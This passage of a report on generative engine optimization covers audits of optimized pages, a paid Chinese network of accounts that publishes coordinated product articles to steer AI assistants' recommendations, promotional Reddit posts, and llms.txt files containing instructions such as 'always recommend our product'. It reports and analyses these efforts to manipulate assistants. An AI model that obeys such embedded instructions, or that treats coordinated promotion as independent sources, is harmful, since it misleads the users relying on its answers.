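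The audit also covers only pages that Google or Gemini returned. If GEO works, those pages contain more of it than the web as a whole, and the audit misses publishers' failed attempts. The detector flagged an average of 9.3% of Gemini's pages and 7.9% of Google's per query. This small gap gives little reason to think publishers wrote most of the flagged pages specifically for assistants.

About half of the flagged pages contained references, 6,663 in all. A language model classed 69.34% of these references as hard to verify, nearly always because the source was promotional, anonymous, user-written or otherwise subject to little editorial control. The other hard-to-verify references led to pages the researchers could not open. The researchers did not test whether the sources supported the claims. A headphone review's link to a forum thread, for example, could count as hard to verify even if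 the thread is accurate. They also did not classify the references on unflagged pages, so the figure cannot show that optimized pages have worse references than others.

### A paid network on Chinese platforms

Publishers can also write for assistants without leaving signs in the text. In *GEOHunter*, researchers mapped a business that publishes articles for paying clients on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then collected the names of little-known brands from those accounts' other articles, searched for more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process.

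The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They analysed 1,985 such accounts and identified 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

The researchers could be certain of payment only for the two articles they ordered. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles and confirmed 60 of the 65 accounts that the rule had accepted. However, the sample contained only seven accounts that the annotator considered independent, and the rule had wrongly accepted five of them. Seven accounts are too few to show how well the rule excludes ordinary writers who cover the same brands.

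Most accounts had almost no audience. The median network account on Bilibili had nine followers, so the business depended on search engines and assistants to find its articles. Nearly all the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and liver tablets.

### How the network's articles changed

As Chinese assistants began to search the web, lists and other articles that recommend products rose from 16% of placements on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while press releases declined. Most of the change came from new accounts. Among accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share rose only from 7% to 10%.

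In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimization (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product. The broadcast used ranked lists as its example. Among the main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles that posed or answered a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%.

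One bicycle brand's campaign published ranking articles until September, then switched to other formats within days. That month, 71 of its 80 articles were not rankings. Many were supposed corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. The switch coincided with a regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing, but the researchers could not establish that the bulletin caused it.

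A filter that looked for ranked lists would have missed most of these newer articles. The coordination between accounts was more persistent. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, another account posted about the same client in 61.5% of an account's active weeks, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted the dates at random. Of the Bilibili titles that reappeared on Baijiahao, 49% did so within an hour.

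Each article may read like an ordinary recommendation, so an assistant that judges pages one at a time could mistake 50 coordinated articles for 50 independent opinions. Checking that an answer matches its sources does not help either. When Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated the network's claim that the bicycle brand was the "king" of its market, the pages it cited did support the claim.

### How much of this reaches assistants

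The researchers put nine shopping questions to nine assistants and traced the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages. Including apparent copies of the network's articles on other websites raised the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, but that count includes honest coverage. For ChatGPT, which the researchers tested through older models, the share was 0% by the two stricter counts and 16% by the loosest.

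The researchers chose questions that the network's articles targeted, so a set of ordinary questions would probably give lower shares. But the strictest count misses accounts and copies that the researchers never found.

The network's clients did not clearly gain from buying more articles. In a separate set of 14 questions, the client appeared in 52% of answers and a leading brand in 68%. Clients with more placements in the previous year did not appear more often, and a test of 40 other clients also found no relationship. But Zhen and colleagues found that assistants named brands much more often when more of the cited pages mentioned those brands. Both results can be true if assistants never retrieve most of the articles clients buy.

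### The same sites before and after

Old copies from web archives would show how a page has changed, which a detector can only infer from a single version. Zhao and Berman used such copies to study 30 news sites, but they counted the parts of each page and did not analyse its wording. Compared with large shopping sites, the news sites added about 50% more advertising and tracking components after ChatGPT's release. The number of elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31%, although this was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Neither change looks like an attempt to win citations, and the study period ended just as AI Overviews arrived.

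HTTP Archive found little change in the features that GEO guides recommend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of mobile home pages with structured data rose from 49% to 50%, and the median length rose from 364 to 378 words. Heading use barely changed. These figures rule out a rapid change across the web, but review sites could have changed a great deal without affecting them.

A better study would compare similar pages that became subject to AI answers at different times. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) made this comparison for visits to Wikipedia, which was possible because Google introduced AI Overviews in some languages before others. Monthly search traffic to English articles fell by about 5% relative to the same articles in German and French. Researchers could use the same design to study the wording of commercial sites that publish in several languages. If only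 the English pages gained summary boxes and direct answers after AI Overviews arrived, that would be much stronger evidence that sites were responding to AI Overviews than a single snapshot.

### Forums and press releases

Most of the evidence from forums comes from moderators. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a Reddit biohacking community accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), the moderators banned new standalone posts on these subjects and confined discussion of them to weekly threads. eMarketer's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* described a similar ban on promotional posts in a business software community.

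Moderators see far more posts than outsiders do, but they have to infer whether a company wrote one to be cited by an AI assistant, because a fake recommendation can also persuade the people who read it on Reddit. Reddit's systems removed 25,000 "spammy" posts and comments a day in early 2026, according to company figures reported in eMarketer's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*, but that count covers spam of every kind.

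There is good evidence that companies use AI to write press releases, but little evidence that they write them for AI to cite. The 24% estimate measures AI use in the wording, not what the company hoped to gain. In the Chinese network, product recommendations partly displaced press releases, so a study of press releases alone could miss publishers who had switched formats.

### Separating assistants from ordinary search

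Much of what looks like GEO would also help a page in an ordinary search engine. For example, the share of the Chinese network's recommendation titles that included the year rose from 11% in 2021 to 51% in 2026, but a current year also attracts people looking through a list of links.

The fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, which Axios reported in August 2026, could provide a cleaner test because only one assistant changed. If companies had been posting on Reddit mainly for ChatGPT, their promotional posts should have declined in the following weeks or moved to sites that ChatGPT still cited. Moderators' removal records could show whether this happened. A small decline would be harder to interpret, since Google's AI products continued to cite Reddit.

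Researchers could compare sites that block assistants' search crawlers with similar sites that admit them. Sites that block the crawlers have less to gain from writing for assistants. So if both groups adopted the same layouts at the same time, ordinary search or fashion would be a more likely cause than assistants. Google's AI Overviews complicate this comparison because they use the same index as Google's ordinary search results.

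An llms.txt file is a more direct sign, because it is meant for language models rather than people. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found one on 11.72% of the sites it sampled. But software generated at least two thirds of the files from templates, and the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41% of them. According to figures in PPC Land, the crawlers that fetch pages for AI answers made only 1.1% of the requests for these files, while tools that check a site's search optimization made 21.7%.

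The contents give a better idea of what owners want. Among 584,107 files, Common Crawl found 3,793 with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and another 102 with openly promotional instructions, such as "always recommend our product". Common Crawl searched for particular phrases, so it probably missed some instructions, but few owners seem to be using the file to demand recommendations.

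## What publishers say they have changed

People who answer questions about generative engine optimization (GEO) sometimes describe what they hope to do, not what they have done.

### Surveys of communications staff and publishers

Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, surveyed 1,115 communications staff between May 14 and June 12, 2026. According to Axios' *Nobody owns GEO*, 73% called GEO at least somewhat important to their strategy, but 29% said nobody in their organization was in charge of it. Another 24% said communications staff were in charge, and 11% named the head of marketing.

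The best evidence of action is that 55% were seeking coverage in respected publications to appear in AI answers. That makes sense for a little-known headphone manufacturer, since Chen and Koudas found that assistants named small vendors far more often when a cited third-party page named them. Seeking coverage leaves no trace on the manufacturer's own website, but the headphone review site would get more emails asking for a review. Muck Rack's customers do this kind of work, so the company benefits if they think it matters.

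Publishers had done less, at least by late 2025. Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* (2026) includes a survey of 40 publisher professionals from the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 40% said their companies had not changed strategy for GEO, and another 13% did not know what it was. The most common changes were conversational formats such as questions and answers (30%), metadata that machines can read more easily (27%) and more subject-matter terms (23%). With only 40 respondents, the true share that had not changed strategy could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%.

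The two most common changes resemble adding FAQ blocks and structured data. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found no significant benefit from either, so some of these publishers may have gained nothing by reworking their pages.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries for its 2026 forecast. They expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years and planned to focus on original reporting and video, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Traditional Google SEO scored −25 on the survey's index of priorities, according to PPC Land. More original reporting would be an improvement, because it gives assistants facts they cannot find elsewhere. But it is expensive, and these are still plans, made by people who expect to lose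 much of their search traffic.

### Trials in newsrooms

Axios has gone further than most publishers. It writes out questions that users are likely to ask, puts them to AI assistants and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes this in a summary of interviews from the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO*. The Reuters Institute calls the work experimental because identical questions can produce different answers and citations.

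Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, predicted that everyone would have to "rethink and reformat" their content for people and AI (VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*). But he recommends Smart Brevity, Axios's existing house style, which puts the most important point first and often uses bullet points. If assistants do favour this style, Axios's success with them is not evidence that it changed its articles. Axios is also working with other companies to see if they can get similar results, which gives it a commercial reason to praise the format.

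Forbes's chief innovation officer, Nina Gould, told Digiday that assistants often cite an article when a heading matches the user's prompt and the text below it defines the answer. She said the practice is much like ordinary SEO and that such articles also tend to bring clicks, but she gave no figures. In July, CNN Newsource (2026) similarly advised local newsrooms to use clear headlines, descriptive subheads, metadata and structured data. A guide like this could change many pages at once, but it does not show how many newsrooms followed it.

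Other editors doubt that anyone knows what works. Shelby Blackley, who directs search strategy at The Athletic, complained to the Reuters Institute that the industry has "such little data". Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, had seen "countless playbooks" with contradictory advice. Despite the enthusiasm about Smart Brevity, VandeHei calls GEO "a black box". Jessie Willms of the Guardian said that newsrooms should do the basics of SEO before they turn to GEO.

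The consultant Clara Soteras was less pessimistic, because publishers can monitor prompts and test different formats. This monitoring and testing is more practical for a large newsroom than for the two headphone reviewers.

Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, spoke to executives at Axios, Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes and found them "measured rather than panicked". They treated GEO as an addition to SEO, whereas the Reuters Institute's respondents gave SEO a low priority. The two groups may be answering different questions, since a publisher can maintain its pages for search engines while choosing not to spend more on them.

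### Advice for people who gain nothing from a click

A government agency has different motives. It wants people to complete a form correctly, so it loses nothing if an assistant explains the form well and people never visit its website. In January 2026, the State of Georgia's *The Secret to Generative Search Success* advised state agencies on writing for AI search.

The guide recommends a format called "How Do I", which covers a whole task on one page. The page explains who qualifies, lists the documents and information they will need, goes through each step in order, and ends with what the agency will do next. The guide advises writers to use plain language, leave out marketing and assume no prior knowledge. It recommends this format over a short FAQ because one question and answer about part of a process may lack context the reader needs.

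In informal tests, Georgia's web team found that assistants retrieved "How Do I" pages more often and kept closer to their wording. The guide gives no numbers. Still, most of its advice would improve a page even if no assistant read it. About 40% of Georgia.gov's users are in urgent situations, and they need a complete list of steps whether they read it on the website or in an assistant's answer.

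For the same reason, these pages would be weak evidence that assistants had changed public writing. The guide says that agencies already following good practice in design and accessibility are well prepared, so an agency might have rewritten a page this way years earlier for its human readers.

### The traffic behind these decisions

Much of the pressure on publishers comes from falling visits. Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement software to publishers, is the source of most of the widely quoted figures:

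| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google Search, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Search's share of North American page views | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | 21% → 12% |
| Search traffic to small publishers | Two years | −60% |
| Search traffic to large publishers | Two years | −22% |
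| All page views | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |

The 40% fall Abu-Fadel reports was twice as steep as the previous year's. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, cautions that a lower share alone does not show that search sent fewer page views, because other sources may have grown. But Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, quotes Chartbeat as saying that overall traffic held steady. If that was true in North America, the drop in search's share from 21% to 12% means about 43% fewer page views from search, close to the figure for Google.

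Small publishers have lost the most. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) defines them as sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, a group that could include the headphone site. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots have not made up the loss, since all of them together supplied less than 1% of page views.

Total page views fell much less than search traffic. Readers increasingly moved from one page to another on the same site, or arrived from emails and messaging apps. Chartbeat considers a 6% fall normal, since 2024 had an unusual number of elections. This may be more reassuring for a newspaper with a popular newsletter than for a review site whose readers visit once, when they want to buy something.

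A British study commissioned by the AOP, an association of online publishers, analysed 10.8 billion page views at eight large publishing groups. Google referrals fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. In *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, Reeves (2026) calculated that they would halve by the third quarter of 2027 if the trend continued. The study is weaker evidence than this headline suggests, because the projection repeats a single quarter's change about nine times. Comparing winter with spring also cannot separate a lasting decline from a seasonal one.

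### How much of the fall AI explains

Chartbeat's figures show that search traffic fell, but not why. The Wikipedia study that compares languages, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, is better suited to finding the cause. Its first version, in February 2026, estimated that AI Overviews had cut visits to English articles by about 15%. The current version estimates that they cut search visits by about 5%.

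Much of the difference comes from how the first version measured the loss. It compared English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and counted the change in daily views. The average English article lost 242 views a day, while the average article in the other languages lost 21. But the English articles started with almost ten times as many views. The falls were 17% and 14%, so most of the apparent effect came from the size of English Wikipedia.

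The current version compares percentage changes in visits from search engines and uses German and French articles instead. It finds no relative fall in English traffic before May 2024, when Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States. The choice of language still affects the result, as a shorter comparison with Japanese gives a loss of 16.5%. The researchers treat that figure only as evidence of the effect's direction, because the Japanese edition's readers differ more from those of the German and French editions.

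A 5% loss on English Wikipedia is about 100 million visits a month. Many of its readers live outside the United States, and only some searches produced an AI Overview, so the effect on searches that did was probably larger than 5%. Other publishers could have lost a larger or smaller share than Wikipedia.

A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews explain only part of the recent decline. In the experiments Liu cites, they cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. Estimates of how often they appeared by late 2025 range from a third of Google searches to just over half. If clicks were spread evenly across searches, AI Overviews would reduce total clicks by 13% to 20% compared with a Google without them. The 40% fall that Chartbeat reported began in July 2025, when many searches already had AI Overviews. If AI is the main cause, other AI products, including ChatGPT and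 Google's AI Mode, must account for some of the rest.

The decline in clicks from Google searches began before AI Overviews and sped up when they spread. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) gives the share of searches that ended without a click as 49% in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026. The share that did lead to a click therefore fell by about a fifth in the five years to 2024, and by about another fifth in the two years after that.

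Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because fewer people were seeking out publishers by name or going straight to their sites. Chartbeat's data appear to conflict with this, since Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct traffic grew as search declined. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, also disputed the larger claims in 2025, saying that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported.

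The cause of the lost traffic matters less for a publisher's decisions than for policy. The headphone site has to find other readers or income whether its visitors went to an AI answer or to YouTube. But if AI answers caused only part of the loss, winning citations or getting rid of the answers would bring back only part of the traffic.

### Staying readable

By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research that Abu-Fadel cites. That figure is now old, and it does not measure how many sites would refuse to appear in AI answers, because some may have blocked only the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data.

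Most publishers would probably lose little traffic directly by blocking chatbots. If chatbots supply less than 1% of page views, an average site that disappeared from all of them would lose less than 1% of its traffic. Google's AI Overviews also send few readers to the pages they cite. In a Pew Research Center study of more than 68,000 searches by 900 Americans, people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview 1% of the time.

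Publishers who let AI companies' crawlers read their sites must therefore expect some benefit other than visits. Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios, told Press Gazette that when people ask about the Middle East or their own community, the answer should be "this is what Axios says" (Brooker (2026), in *LLM citation mastery*). Eeman suggests that citations could also help a publisher negotiate. A publisher that appears in 80% of answers on a subject can tell an AI company that it is hard to replace, while one that has blocked the company's crawlers has no such figure.

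Eeman also proposes a compromise in which publishers protect their premium journalism and leave other articles open. This would keep a publisher's name in some answers, but assistants would learn mostly from non-premium articles, as in Peyronnet's model, where the best publishers leave first.

### What different payments reward

A publisher that lets assistants use its work may be able to charge for it. The form of payment affects what the publisher has reason to write:

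- A lump sum pays the same amount however often the assistant uses the work. People Inc., a magazine publisher, has a deal like this with OpenAI, which its chief executive, Neil Vogel, calls "all you can eat". It gives the publisher no immediate reason to chase citations, though a good record might help when the contract comes up for renewal.
- Payment per use depends on how much an AI product draws on the work. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which also includes People Inc., works in this way. A publisher then has the same reasons to edit its pages as one that wants citations.
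- Payment per crawl charges a fee whenever a crawler fetches a page, even if the assistant never uses it. This favours sites with many pages that crawlers visit often.
- A revenue share, like the pool that Yahoo pays into, divides money among publishers. One publisher's share can shrink because others contributed more.

Small publishers rarely have time to negotiate separate contracts. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives them a standard way to state their terms in a format crawlers can read, and an associated collective negotiates for many sites at once. But the format works only if AI companies follow the stated terms. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. told Digiday that some AI companies still take his company's content without permission.

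The payments may also be too small to replace the revenue from a reader. *Impact of AI Search Summaries* uses a range of about $9 to $31 in advertising revenue per thousand page views. At $0.001 a page, the low end of the AI payments Rijo reported, a thousand fetches would earn $1. A site would therefore need 9 to 31 paid fetches to make up for the advertising revenue from one lost page view, and more if that view would also have led to a sales commission.

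RSL's founder, Doug Leeds, argues that payment would make AI companies more willing to reveal which sources they use, since they would want those sources to continue. But payment per use could also encourage operators to choose sources by price. If two pages contain the same noise measurement, the operator has a reason to choose the cheaper one, even if its publisher copied the result from the other.

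Axios provides the clearest sign that a payment changed what a publisher produced. In January 2025 it signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI, under which its journalism appears in ChatGPT with credit and links. Brooker reports that the deal has been cited as a direct reason for Axios Local's expansion into nine new communities this year, for a total of 43. Expanding local reporting is a more valuable response than changing a site's layout, because local reporting can add facts that few other sites have.

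This is still only one case. Axios Local was also expanding to become profitable, and might have entered some of those communities without OpenAI's money. The money made the work possible, but Axios chose the communities and stories itself, rather than following a citation policy.

### The right to refuse

Publishers have asked US courts to limit Google's use of their work. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025. According to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026), they objected that Google used their content in AI answers without paying them or giving them a meaningful way to opt out. They sued under antitrust law, which restricts how a dominant company may use its power.

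The dispute was still open in late August 2026, when *Judge Questions Google AI, Spam Update Fallout* (Southern, 2026) covered a judge's questions to Google. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes his central reasoning, which was that the companies had shown only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they left their content open, and "an expectation is not an agreement."

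Under this ruling, the implicit exchange that Microsoft described gave Chegg and Penske no antitrust claim when Google changed its side of it.

In *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, Rao (2026) counts the decision as publishers' second major defeat of the year. A court had already dismissed a similar suit. Columbia Journalism Review describes a suit in which two small news publishers accused Google of having become "America's largest news publisher".

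American publishers can nevertheless use Google's opt-out setting to keep their articles out of its AI answers while staying in its ordinary results. They have that choice because Google decided to offer it, not because of a victory in these cases. Mehta's ruling also does not address copyright law, so it does not settle whether a publisher could demand payment for an AI answer built from its articles.
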